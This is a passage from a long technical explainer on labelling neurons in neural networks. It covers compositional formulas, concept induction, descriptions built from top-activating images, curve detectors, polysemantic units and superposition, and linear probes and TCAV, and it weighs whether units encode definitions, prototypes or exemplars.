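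Researchers use only short formulas, which helps because most ways of dividing up a set of images have no short formula, so finding one that fits well is informative. But a short formula can also misstate the conditions. The usual search uses each concept only once and adds it to the end of the formula, so it cannot produce "at least two of three". If all eight combinations of properties are equally common, the best available formula is "(spokes AND rim) OR hub", or one of its two counterparts with a different property standing alone. It is true of five combinations, including all four that activate the units, so its score is 4/5, or 0.8. That is far higher than any real unit's score mentioned above, but the formula implies that a hub is enough by itself, which is false for all three units. Showing the unit an image with only a hub would expose the mistake.

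The same caution applies to how distinctive the formulas are. With one concept per label, 42% of the labels that Mu and Andreas found belonged to a single unit. The figure rose to 97% with three concepts and 100% with ten. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that units are specialised, but with billions of possible formulas, two units would rarely get the same one even if their responses were nearly identical.

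### Different formulas for different activation ranges

The three imaginary units can be told apart if each level of response gets its own formula. The prototype unit responds most strongly to images with all three properties, and next most strongly to images with exactly two. The exemplar unit reverses this order. The rule unit responds equally to both kinds of image.

Clustered Compositional Explanations, a method by La Rosa and colleagues, uses a clustering algorithm to sort a unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest. A beam search then finds a formula of up to three concepts for each range. In untrained networks, units got certain colour and background labels in every range, so these labels indicate that the search found nothing specific. In a ResNet-18, 93% of the sampled units got one of these labels in the weakest range, and 37% did in the second weakest.

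In the stronger ranges, La Rosa and colleagues report that formulas tend to go from general things such as buildings and sky to more specific objects, which they call "progressive specialization". One unit responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Another had unrelated formulas in different ranges, including a windmill, a closet and an amusement park. They counted a unit as polysemantic if any of its five formulas were unrelated. About 85% of units met this criterion, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found in the top range alone. La Rosa and colleagues stress that these judgements are subjective.

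If the formula changes with the activation range, the one for the top range defines at most what the unit responds to strongly, and the boundary of the concept then depends on where the researcher puts the cut-off. The street unit roughly fits the prototype account, with the most specific cases at the top and looser matches below. But La Rosa and colleagues observe that weaker activations often surround the object that produces the strongest ones, so some of the general labels may instead describe an object's surroundings. Asking people how typical the images in each range are would help to decide between these explanations. The windmill unit is harder to reconcile with any single definition or prototype.

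### Concept induction: testing a label on new images

In the studies described so far, researchers looked for the formula and scored it on the same annotated images. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, separated the two steps. Their method, concept induction, uses description logic, a family of formal languages for stating which classes things belong to and how the classes are related. For background knowledge it has a hierarchy of about two million classes taken from Wikipedia. It works as follows:

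1. Run 1,370 images through the network, here a ResNet50V2 trained on ten kinds of scene, and record the activations of the 64 units in a layer near the output.
2. For each unit, collect the positive images, which reach at least 80% of its maximum activation, and the negative images, which reach at most 20%.
3. Link each image to the hierarchy through the names of the objects in it, such as "door".
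4. Search for a class expression that is true of the positive images and false of the negative ones.

The search ranks expressions by coverage:

coverage = (positives that satisfy the expression + negatives that do not) / (all positives and negatives)

With 20 positives and 80 negatives, an expression that holds for 18 of the positives and 4 of the negatives has a coverage of (18 + 76)/100 = 0.94, but an expression that held for no image would still score 0.80. Most of the resulting labels were a single class or two classes joined by AND, such as "footboard AND chain". Images between 20% and 80% of the maximum belong to neither set, so the method ignores the intermediate cases that would help to distinguish a definition from a prototype.

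Dalal and colleagues tested each label by using it as a search term on Google Images. For the unit labelled "cross walk", they collected 233 pictures and ran 186 of them through the network. The unit was active for 165 of the 186 (88.7%), and for 28.9% of the pictures found with other units' labels. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its own pictures activated the unit, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026), which applies concept induction to sound, requires only 50%, but counts a unit as active only when it exceeds 60% of its maximum activation.

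For the 20 units with confirmed labels, Dalal and colleagues then used the remaining pictures to run a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether a unit's activations rank higher for its own label than for other labels. The "cross walk" unit had a mean activation of 4.17 for the 47 pictures with its label and 0.67 for the others. Nineteen units passed the test.

Passing this test is only modest evidence for a label. The Mann-Whitney statistic counts the same pairs of images as the AUC score in INVERT. A pass shows only that the AUC differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain, whereas a unit that separated members from non-members would have an AUC close to 1. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) repeated the procedure with another network and dataset in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 units, and 29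 of these passed the statistical test. One was a "fence" unit that was active for all of its fence pictures, but also for 79% of the pictures found with other labels.

### Error margins

Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, measured how often units respond to images outside their label. They did this at four thresholds, set as shares of each unit's maximum activation. The table gives the percentage of images without the labelled object that exceeded each threshold:

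| Label and units | Above 0 | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central reservation (unit 43) | 85.0 | 58.0 | 19.7 | 2.9 |
| Buffet (unit 62) | 32.7 | 12.4 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Skyscraper (unit 54) | 70.4 | 26.9 | 7.1 | 0.9 |
| Skyscraper (units 22, 54 and 63 all active) | 29.1 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The unit for central reservations, the strips that divide the two sides of a road, was active for 95.5% of pictures of them, but also for 85% of other pictures. Its false responses became rarer at each higher threshold. A unit that applied a definition of "central reservation" would not respond to the other pictures. The gradual decline better fits a unit that measures similarity, though it would also fit one that adds up signs of a road for a later layer to use. It would help to know whether the false responses are to pictures of similar things. This may be true of the "cross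 walk" unit, since Dalal and colleagues conjecture in the earlier study that other road elements activate it.

Dalal and colleagues checked the margins on different images by paying people to complete the annotations of 1,050 pictures from ADE20K, the dataset behind the original labels. The rates were mostly lower on these pictures. For central reservations, they were 44.9%, 34.3%, 14.9% and 3.8%.

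They misread the margins, concluding that at most about 12.4% of buffet detections are wrong when the buffet unit exceeds 20% of its maximum. That figure is the share of images without a buffet that activate the unit. The share of detections that are wrong also depends on how common buffets are. If 10 of 1,000 images show a buffet and the unit responds to all ten, it will also respond to about 120 of the other 990, so about 92% of its detections will be wrong.

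The skyscraper rows suggest that a group of units can come closer to a sharp condition than its members do. Requiring all three units to be active kept 95.4% of the skyscraper pictures and removed most of the false responses. The formula here is a conjunction of units instead of words. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) applies this idea to the latents of sparse autoencoders.

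### What happens when the vocabulary changes

A formula can only combine the concepts on the researcher's list. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, let the user choose the list and had a separate model outline each concept in the images. Using the same concept list, they compared formulas based on the model's outlines with formulas based on human outlines. In the strongest of five activation ranges, the two sets shared only 56% of their labels. Sometimes the difference was slight, as when "CD player" became "video player". In other cases neither version had the right word. One unit seemed to respond to shop windows, which were not on the list, and its formula combined terms such as "trade name" and "brand name". After La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, the formula included them and its IoU rose.

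A label can score well even when the vocabulary doesn't suit the network. La Rosa and Gilpin used pictures of ordinary scenes to examine a network trained to classify birds. For one unit, the label "pool table" reached an IoU of 0.328, nearly twice the score of the sports-field formula, although pool tables have nothing to do with classifying birds.

*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) builds description-logic expressions from ranges of measured image properties instead of object names. It uses 338 measurements of texture, edges, brightness and similar properties, taken from small patches of farm and plant photographs that were mostly background. A pairing of a unit with a property counted only if the difference in activation on new images was both statistically significant and large enough. Of 48,013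 pairings, 27.4% passed. The average rate was 40.2% in the middle layers and 12.0% in the deepest ones. Deep units may respond to things that these measurements can't express, or the patches may have contained little for them to respond to.

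## Descriptions written from the images that activate a unit most

A search over formulas can only combine labels that somebody has already given to the images. Most current systems avoid this limit by using a model to describe what the images that activate a unit most have in common. The label can then be any phrase, such as "corners of picture frames", and nobody has to outline concepts by hand. However, the phrase may be based on only 20 images out of tens of thousands, so it describes the unit's strongest responses and gives little information about the others.

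### From top images to a phrase

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Run a large collection of images through the network and keep those that activate the unit most, often cropped to the region responsible.
2. Have a model that handles both images and language describe what these images have in common.
3. Score the description, for instance by checking whether new images that fit it also activate the unit.

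Three systems from 2022 to 2024, MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and MAIA, differ mainly in the second step. MILAN uses a captioning network that learned from descriptions people had written for thousands of units. Such a network could easily settle on phrases that suit almost any picture. MILAN therefore scores a phrase d by how much more probable it is for the unit's top image regions, E, than it is in general:

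score(d) = log p(d given E) − λ log p(d)

λ sets the penalty for common phrases. Suppose that λ = 1 and that "object" has a probability of 0.2 for these regions and 0.1 in general, while "spoked wheel" has probabilities of 0.05 and 0.001. "Object" scores log 2, or about 0.7, and "spoked wheel" scores log 50, or about 3.9. MILAN would choose "spoked wheel", although "object" is the more probable description of the regions.

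CLIP-Dissect again chooses from a list of words, but the list can have many thousands of entries and the images need no labels. It uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to estimate how well each word fits each image. It then picks the word whose estimates best match the unit's activations across the images, giving most weight to the strongest activations.

MAIA uses a language model that can also process images. The model starts from the unit's top images, proposes a description and writes small programs to test it. These programs can generate new images or edit existing ones. If all the top images show dogs on grass, MAIA can measure the unit's response to a dog on sand and to grass without a dog. MILAN and CLIP-Dissect use only existing images, so they can't separate properties that always occur together in the collection.

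Some newer systems depend less on the top images. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) doesn't use them. It raises a feature's activation while the network processes a blank image, and a language model describes the effect. The description therefore covers what the feature contributes to later layers, which may differ from what activates it. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system for language models, groups the inputs that activate a neuron before describing them. Several AI agents then revise the descriptions based on how well those descriptions predict activations.

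### What the top images can hide

Labelling a unit from its top images assumes that its strongest responses represent the rest, and that one phrase can describe them all. Both assumptions suit a feature with a single peak, as the prototype account predicts. The top images are then close to the central case, and looser versions of the same thing produce weaker responses.

If a feature has several peaks, a description written from the top images can miss some of them. Suppose a unit responds equally strongly to cats and cars, but the collection has ten cats for every car. Each of the top 20 images has a 10 in 11 chance of showing a cat, so the probability that all 20 do is (10/11)^20, or about 15%. If the response to cars is slightly weaker, cars may be missing from the top images entirely. Even if two cars do appear, a model that has to name one common property may ignore them. Kopf, Feldhus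 and colleagues, in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), call this an "illusion of monosemanticity", meaning that a unit seems to have a single concept because the method allows only one.

Top images that look alike are also weaker evidence for a description than they seem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2021 study of a language model, in which Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found coherent patterns in the top examples of random directions about as often as in those of trained neurons. In Network Dissection's rotation test, by contrast, random axes matched far fewer distinct concepts than units did. Both results can be true, because the inputs that activate any direction most may resemble one another without matching a concept on a list. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) cites the same study for the finding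 that a neuron's description can change with the dataset.

### Curve detectors across the full range of activation

In 2020, researchers studied ten units in much more detail. The units are in layer 3b of InceptionV1, an early ImageNet classifier, and each responds to curves at a particular angle. Together they cover nearly all angles. Most of the experiments were on unit 379. Many of its top images show clocks, so a system that described only the top images might well have labelled it "clock".

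The researchers instead sampled images at every level of the unit's response, measured before the network sets negative values to zero. This raw value averages about −200 and is positive in only 11% of cases.

| Raw value | What the images mostly show |
|---|---|
| Highest | Curves close to the preferred shape and angle |
| Slightly positive | Imperfect curves, such as ones that are too flat or at a slightly wrong angle |
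| Near zero | Straight lines or no arc, and some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Most negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

One of the researchers then sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The sample had a fixed number of images from each band of activation, and the categories were curve, imperfect curve, unrelated image and opposing curve (more than 45 degrees off). The categories separated cleanly by activation, but the researcher had labelled many images that activated the unit as unrelated. When the researchers traced which units in the previous layer had driven the response, they found faint curves in many of these images. They concluded that the unit was sometimes better than a person at finding curves. However, they checked only images that had activated the unit, so they could not have found curves that it missed.

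Strong responses are very rare. After correcting for how common each level of activation is, the researchers found that most images labelled as curves activated the unit weakly or not at all, which they attributed partly to labelling errors. They also calculated that curves and imperfect curves contributed 55% of the unit's average activation, and attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activated the unit by mistake. A description of the top images would have covered only a small part of this activity, even though "curve" is a good label.

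Photographs don't come with measured angles and radii, so the researchers also drew their own curves. Some of these drawings activated units by up to 24 standard deviations more than the average image. A unit's response follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks around its preferred angle. Units respond to curves with a wide range of radii, and respond partially to straight edges, which are curves of infinite radius, within a narrow band of angles. Tight curves activate a unit over a wider range of angles than flat ones because they contain more directions, and a full circle contains all of them. Colour made little difference.

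To test whether the units respond only to curves or to any shape in the right orientation, the researchers drew pairs of straight lines that meet at a corner. A unit responded moderately when one line followed the direction of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole corner came closest to that curve. The researchers then rounded the corner in stages, and the peak response rose at each stage.

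### What a definition of "curve" leaves unexplained

A precise definition might call a line curved if its direction changes steadily along its length. Every arc of a circle, at any angle and radius, meets this condition, while a straight line or a sharp corner does not. A unit that applied the definition would respond equally to all arcs and never to corners. Unit 379 responds more strongly to some arcs than to others, and it responds partially to corners. Adding a condition such as "within 45 degrees of the preferred angle" would account for where the response stops, but not for its bell shape inside that range, the partial response to corners or the increase in that response as the corners become rounder.

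The prototype account explains all three. The response peaks at a central case and falls off with distance. One property can also partly make up for another, since a corner that lacks roundness still gets some response if its lines run in the right directions. The central case seems purer than most photographs, because a bare drawing can activate the unit so strongly. In that respect it resembles the undistorted dot patterns in Posner and Keele's experiment.

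An exemplar rule with low sensitivity would also produce a single smooth peak, so the response curve doesn't rule out exemplars. But it shows little sign of separate peaks around particular training images, which would favour them. We also shouldn't read much into the partial responses to partial matches, since almost any weighted sum would produce them. Later layers could still apply a strict condition to the ten units together.

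Some results don't fully fit any of the accounts. Barely visible changes in angle or curvature sometimes changed the response by several standard deviations, so the similarity the unit measures is not simply closeness in angle and radius. Small lines at right angles to a curve, like the marks around a clock face, also increased the response. The researchers considered several explanations for this but did not settle on one.

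In the layer before 3b, curve units have a weaker second peak 180 degrees from the first, which someone looking only at the top images would probably miss. In the layer after 3b, unit 406 seemed to detect upward-facing curves but also responded at two other angles. This confused the researchers until they looked at photographs and saw that the unit was responding to tilted circles, such as the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, which explained all three responses.

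### The unit for cats and cars

Another unit in InceptionV1 became the standard example of a polysemantic unit because it responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. This behavior has at least three possible explanations. The network may have two features that happen to share a unit. It may have one disjunctive concept, "cat face or car front". Or the unit may respond to a single pattern that occurs in both, perhaps one that people have no word for.

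For years the usual explanation was that two features share the unit because of superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network that needs more features than it has units gives them overlapping directions in activation space, so that a single unit takes part in several unrelated features. This works as long as the features rarely occur together. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating superposition and polysemantic units as the same thing, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives a reason. Suppose a layer has two units and two features, cat and car, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent:

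- Unit 1 = (cat + car)/√2
- Unit 2 = (cat − car)/√2

Unit 1 responds equally to cats and cars, although there are as many units as features. The next layer can recover the cat feature exactly by computing (unit 1 + unit 2)/√2. So a mixed unit doesn't by itself show that the network has more features than units.

A unit that responds to both cats and cars could carry one disjunctive concept or two separate features. Its activations would be the same in either case, so the formula "cat OR car" would fit both equally well. Later layers should use other units to distinguish cats from cars if the unit carries two features, but they can process both the same way if it carries one disjunctive concept.

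Shone and Dunlap examined what each neuron in a language model contributes to the output. One neuron was active both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about who wrote a Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron made "John" more likely in both cases, even though the inputs that trigger it have almost nothing in common. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute different things on different occasions, and no such figure exists for the cat-and-car unit.

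Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, supported the shared-pattern reading in a 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped to establish the older view but now argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata concluded that the cat-and-car unit responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. If this is right, the unit responds to a single pattern that people have a word for, but labellers had not thought of it.

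*What are polysemantic neurons*, a forum explainer, describes an older test of a different shared property, "sleekness". A unit that detected sleekness should also respond to snakes and ferrets, but the explainer reports that researchers found units like this one respond only to cats and cars. If that is literally true, it is also evidence against the V shape, since many other things contain one. The test that worked for curves would be more decisive. A unit that detects V shapes should respond to a V drawn on a plain background and stop responding to a car when someone edits the V out.

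Superposition predicts that units will mix unrelated features more when a network has less room, but Cammarata's broader evidence shows no such increase. Almost none of the units in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. In smaller versions, units covered broader categories, such as a single unit for many kinds of car, instead of unrelated ones. Cammarata alone judged which units were interpretable, and offers the essay as a working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

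Cammarata proposes that most of the remaining mixed units start with one pattern and add related ones during training. In Cammarata's example, a neuron for the letters "iy" later came to respond to "diy" as well, and then to the full phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters are never adjacent. This is closer to a family resemblance, like that of Rosch and Mervis's items AB, BC and CD, than to a single hidden pattern. No set of common properties would define such a unit, and the average of its triggers might not activate it, so a set of examples would describe it better.

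A unit that seems mixed may still encode a single pattern that has no name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that networks may represent concepts that people lack the vocabulary to describe. A comment on the superposition post compares such a unit to an instrument that measures entropy. To someone who doesn't know the concept, the instrument would seem polysemantic, responding sometimes to heat and sometimes to the mixing of gases. But one could say this of almost any mixed unit, so the claim is informative only if someone can use the supposed pattern to predict what else will activate the unit, even without a word for it.

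### Splitting a unit by what drives it

Whether cats and cars activate a unit for the same reason can be checked by looking one layer back. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, in *PURE*, do this for the 100 images that activate a unit most. For each image, they estimate how much every unit i in the previous layer contributes to the activation of the chosen unit k:

contribution of i = A_i × ∂A_k/∂A_i

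A_i and A_k are the two activations, and the derivative is how quickly A_k changes with A_i. Two images can both produce an activation of 8 through different units, with contributions from units a and b of (8, 0) for one image and (0, 8) for the other. PURE groups the images by these contributions and treats each group as a separate "virtual" neuron.

In ResNet classifiers trained on ImageNet, Dreyer and colleagues found a unit that responded to both lipstick and boars, and another that responded to white spots on dark round objects and on birds' wings. They also compared PURE with grouping images by the activations of the whole layer. PURE's groups were more distinct from one another as measured by CLIP, which they used in place of human judges. Whole-layer activations also reflect things that don't matter to the unit. For example, images that activated a unit for vegetation on the horizon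 could have very different whole-layer activations because some contained boats and others airplanes.

PURE assigns a new image to the group whose average contributions are closest to its own. This is a prototype rule, so each group occupies a convex region in the space of contributions. A group with several clusters would not fit this scheme well. Activation through two different sets of earlier units also does not prove that a unit encodes two concepts, since a network might recognise a wheel from the side by its spokes and from the front by its tread. But if a V shape explains the cat-and-car unit, both kinds of image should activate it largely through the same earlier units.

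Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, go further and rebuild the network so that each part of a polysemantic channel becomes a channel of its own. One channel in their ResNet-50 responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. The average contributions for the two classes had a cosine similarity of 0.47, where 1 would mean identical routes and 0 unrelated ones. Hesse and colleagues counted anything below 0.5 as polysemantic, so this channel only just qualified, and its two routes overlap considerably.

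They replace the channel with three. One leaves out inputs specific to cauliflowers, one leaves out inputs specific to clocks, and the third keeps only the inputs specific to neither. The network adds the first two and subtracts the third, so that the shared inputs aren't counted twice. Suppose clock inputs contribute 6, cauliflower inputs 1 and shared inputs 2, for a total of 9. The new channels then give 8 + 3 − 2 = 9, so the network's output stays the same. Across all the channels they split, the new channels averaged 114% or 125% of the original activation on their own class, and −9% or −21% on the other class.

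The split depends on ImageNet's classes, so the method finds two concepts only where two classes are involved. *DUNE* (2026) also aims to split units without reducing the network's accuracy.

Other methods write several descriptions per unit without changing the network. PRISM, which Kopf and colleagues developed for language models, gives a neuron more than one description if the inputs that activate it fall into distinct groups. In *SPICE*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues criticise earlier methods for fixing the number of groups by hand. When researchers used similarity to group the images that most activated one vision unit, they got two groups with a distance cut-off from about 16 to 28, and three with a cut-off of 15. Whether a unit has two concepts or three may thus depend on the chosen cut-off and have no answer in the network itself.

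### Testing the descriptions

A description can be too broad or too narrow, and common tests catch only one of these errors. Checking that the unit's top images fit the description misses descriptions that are too broad, while checking that new images fitting the description activate the unit misses those that are too narrow. A useful score has to penalise both errors, which requires images from outside the top group. The two tests by Oikarinen and colleagues check for both.

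Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, test descriptions of language-model neurons in four ways: by using them to pick out the inputs that activate the neuron, tell its different kinds of response apart, predict its activations and produce new inputs that should activate it. Predicting activations is the most relevant test for the structure of a concept, because it can cover moderate responses as well as strong ones. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that sparse autoencoders in vision had lacked a comparable automated score.

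*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a model to judge whether a unit has one concept. The model sees the unit's top 20 images, with the active regions highlighted, and decides whether a single visual feature explains them all. The study also varied the number of images and checked the judgements with a separate prediction task. But a unit with a second, weaker peak in its responses could still pass as having one concept.

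In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) score how mixed a unit is. They use CLIP to sort the 50 image patches that activate it most into two to five clusters. The score is the product of three numbers, which measure how well separated the clusters are, how closely they match the dataset's classes and how clearly each one fits a single phrase. Each number is supposed to show how far the unit exceeds chance.

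For separation, the chance level comes from randomly rotating the points that represent the patches. A rotation leaves all distances between points unchanged, so the clusters stay equally well separated. The unit's separation therefore equals its chance level, and the formula gives 0.5. Every unit gets this value, apart from small variations in the clustering, so this part of the score can't distinguish between units. The match with classes is also a doubtful sign of mixing, because a unit for dogs could score highly if its patches form one cluster per breed. This may partly explain why Gupta and Kumar find much higher scores in later layers, where units tend to be closer to the classes.

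They also tested the clusters by replacing the image patch that most activated a unit. A replacement patch that matched one of the unit's clusters raised its activation significantly more than a random patch did. This is better evidence that the clusters affect the unit's activation, although both patterns could still belong to one broad concept.

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) had 481 people judge top images across three experiments. In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that did not, then chose which of two new images belonged with the strongly activating ones. For 80 units in ResNet50, they chose correctly 78.8% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

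Colin and colleagues noticed that participants could often succeed without finding the pattern. If all the weakly activating images showed monkeys, participants only had to reject the new image with a monkey. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with weakly activating images from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, and accuracy fell to 76.2%. If people either see the pattern or guess, this corresponds to seeing it in about 52% of trials. For directions that a dictionary-learning method had extracted from each unit's top images, accuracy was 85.1%, or about 70% of trials on the same assumption. The gap suggests that the top images of many units mix several patterns. After inspecting the trials, Colin and colleagues think that matching the categories only partly removed the shortcut.

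## Linear probes and concept activation vectors

With the methods described so far, researchers start with a unit and look for words that describe it. They can also start with a concept, such as "striped", and look for it in the activations of a whole layer. They usually do this with a linear probe, a small classifier that compares a weighted sum of the layer's activations with a cut-off. Probes detect many concepts well, but this kind of rule can express a definition as easily as a comparison with a prototype.

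### Training a probe

A researcher collects images that show the concept and images that don't, runs them through the network without changing it, and records one layer's activations, x. The probe has a weight for each activation, written together as w, and a constant b:

score(x) = w·x + b = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + w_dx_d + b

The probe classifies an image as showing the concept if its score is above zero. Logistic regression, a common type of probe, also turns the score into a probability:

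P(concept given x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−score(x)))

Training adjusts the weights in small steps to raise the probability for images with the concept and lower it for the others. Suppose a layer has two units and training ends with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. An image with activations (3, 1) scores 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, a probability of 0.98. An image with activations (1, 2) scores −1, a probability of 0.27. The points that score zero form the probe's boundary, which is a straight line here and a flat surface in higher dimensions.

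The probe's accuracy means little unless the researcher measures it on new images. A convolutional layer with 512 channels and 14 by 14 positions gives 100,352 numbers per image. With so many dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate a few hundred images perfectly, even if their labels are random.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the term "probe" and found that the linear separability of classes increases steadily with depth. It explains that a classifier's last layer can only separate classes linearly, so training pushes the earlier layers towards making that possible. Training doesn't directly push them to make concepts like "striped" separable, because the network isn't trained to output those concepts.

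### TCAV: does the concept affect the answer?

A successful probe shows that a layer contains information about a concept, but the network may not use that information. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) to measure whether a class score is sensitive to a concept. To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra":

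1. Collect images of striped things and a set of random images.
2. Record their activations f(x) in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets.
4. Take the vector v that is at right angles to the boundary, points to the striped side and has length 1. This is the concept activation vector, which is the probe's weights divided by their length.
5. For each zebra photograph x, calculate how quickly the network's zebra score h changes as the activations move in the direction of v. This is a directional derivative:

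   S(x) = lim (ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x))·v

6. Calculate the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive:

   TCAV score = (zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (all zebra photographs)

Suppose v = (0.8, 0.6). If the gradient ∇h is (2, −1) for one photograph, S = 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, so moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score. If the gradient is (−1, 1) for another, S = −0.2. If nine out of ten photographs have a positive S, the TCAV score is 0.9. Only the sign of S matters, so a photograph with S = 0.001 counts as much as one with S = 1.0.

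Any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images, and keep a result only if the average score differs significantly from 0.5. In GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), "dotted" had a high score for zebras in one layer but failed this test. Among the results that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept for zebras.

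They also checked TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could measure independently. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture. The captions were always correct in one training set, while random words replaced some or all of them in the others. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to measure how much each one relied on the object. All four relied mainly on the object to recognise cabs, and TCAV gave the object a higher score than the caption. For cucumbers, both reliance on the object and the object's TCAV score rose as the captions became less reliable. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps, which highlight the most influential pixels, correctly identified whether the object or the caption was more important only 52% of the time.

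### Why one boundary fits definitions and prototypes

In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) define a concept as any function that gives each input a number from 0 to 1. They describe TCAV's classifier as a linear probe followed by a cut-off. Neither description specifies how the concept is structured, and algebra shows that this structure can't be inferred from a linear rule.

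Take prototypes first. Let m1 be the average activation of images with the concept and m0 the average of images without it. An image x is nearer to m1 if

|x − m1|² < |x − m0|²

Both sides contain |x|², which cancels when we multiply them out:

2(m1 − m0)·x > |m1|² − |m0|²

This is a weighted sum compared with a cut-off, so a linear probe can express it exactly. The match extends to probabilities. If similarity is exp(−c × squared distance), the choice formula for prototypes becomes the formula for logistic regression. (Other measures of distance can give a boundary that isn't flat.)

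A definition can be linear too. If each of n properties is coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, an item has all n exactly when their sum is greater than n − 0.5, and at least k of them exactly when the sum is greater than k − 0.5. A property that must be absent gets a weight of −1, so "bachelor" is adult + male − married > 1.5.

The two kinds of rule can even be identical. Suppose that wheels have spokes, a rim and a hub, so that m1 = (1, 1, 1). The rule "nearer to m1 than to m0" then depends on which images the researcher uses for comparison:

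| Comparison images | m0 | Linear rule | The same rule as a condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three properties | (0, 0, 0) | sum > 1.5 | At least two of the three |
| Exactly two of the three, with each pair equally common | (2/3, 2/3, 2/3) | sum > 2.5 | All three |

Comparing wheels with near misses turns a prototype rule into a strict definition, even though the prototype itself stays the same. A linear probe that detects wheels perfectly therefore can't show whether the network has a definition of a wheel or a prototype. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) found that the choice of comparison images could substantially change the meaning of a concept vector in a network that classifies skin lesions.

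The rule for "all three" is equivalent to a definition only if each property is fully present or fully absent. If the layer represents a very clear rim as 2, a hub as 1 and missing spokes as 0, the sum is 3 and the image qualifies without spokes. Researchers could test for this by exaggerating one property while removing another. A linear probe's score also differs from similarity to a prototype, because the score keeps rising beyond the average. With m0 at zero, an image at (3, 3, 3) scores higher than the prototype at (1, 1, 1), while a feature with prototype structure would respond less to that image than to the prototype.

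A probe may also combine features itself. If a layer represents "adult", "male" and "married" separately, a probe can detect bachelors even though nothing in the network corresponds to "bachelor". In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) describe a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer using two Gleason scores, which describe the tumour, and other patient data. Doctors combine the two scores into a grade from 1 to 5, which the network never received. Linear classifiers nevertheless detected each grade in the network's activations with 90–100% accuracy. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the network had implicitly identified the grades. But the layer may have only preserved the two scores, and the classifiers may have combined them.

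### What a flat boundary cannot separate

Suppose that a picture shows two discs, each black (0) or white (1), and the concept is "the discs have different colours". This is the logical relation called exclusive or. A linear rule a × left + b × right > t would have to satisfy four conditions:

- It includes (1, 0), so a > t.
- It includes (0, 1), so b > t.
- It excludes (0, 0), so t ≥ 0.
- It excludes (1, 1), so a + b ≤ t.

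The first two conditions give a + b > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b > t, which contradicts the last condition. So no linear rule exists for this concept, even though it has a precise definition.

A later layer could solve the problem with a unit that is 1 only when both discs are white. The rule left + right − 2 × both > 0.5 is then correct for all four pictures. So when a probe fails, the concept may still have a definition, and a probe on a deeper layer may succeed.

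Crabbé and van der Schaar give a more natural example. A network can tell tigers, lions, cows and zebras apart without putting the striped animals on one side of a straight line. It could place the four classes at the corners of a square, with tigers opposite zebras and lions opposite cows. A straight line can then separate any one class from the rest, but no straight line can separate the two striped classes from the other two.

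### Concept Activation Regions and stored examples

To handle such cases, Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the flat boundary with similarity to examples. Let κ(x, y) be a measure of how close two points in activation space are, such as exp(−c × squared distance). The concept density at x is then:

ρ(x) = (average κ between x and the examples with the concept) − (average κ between x and the examples without it)

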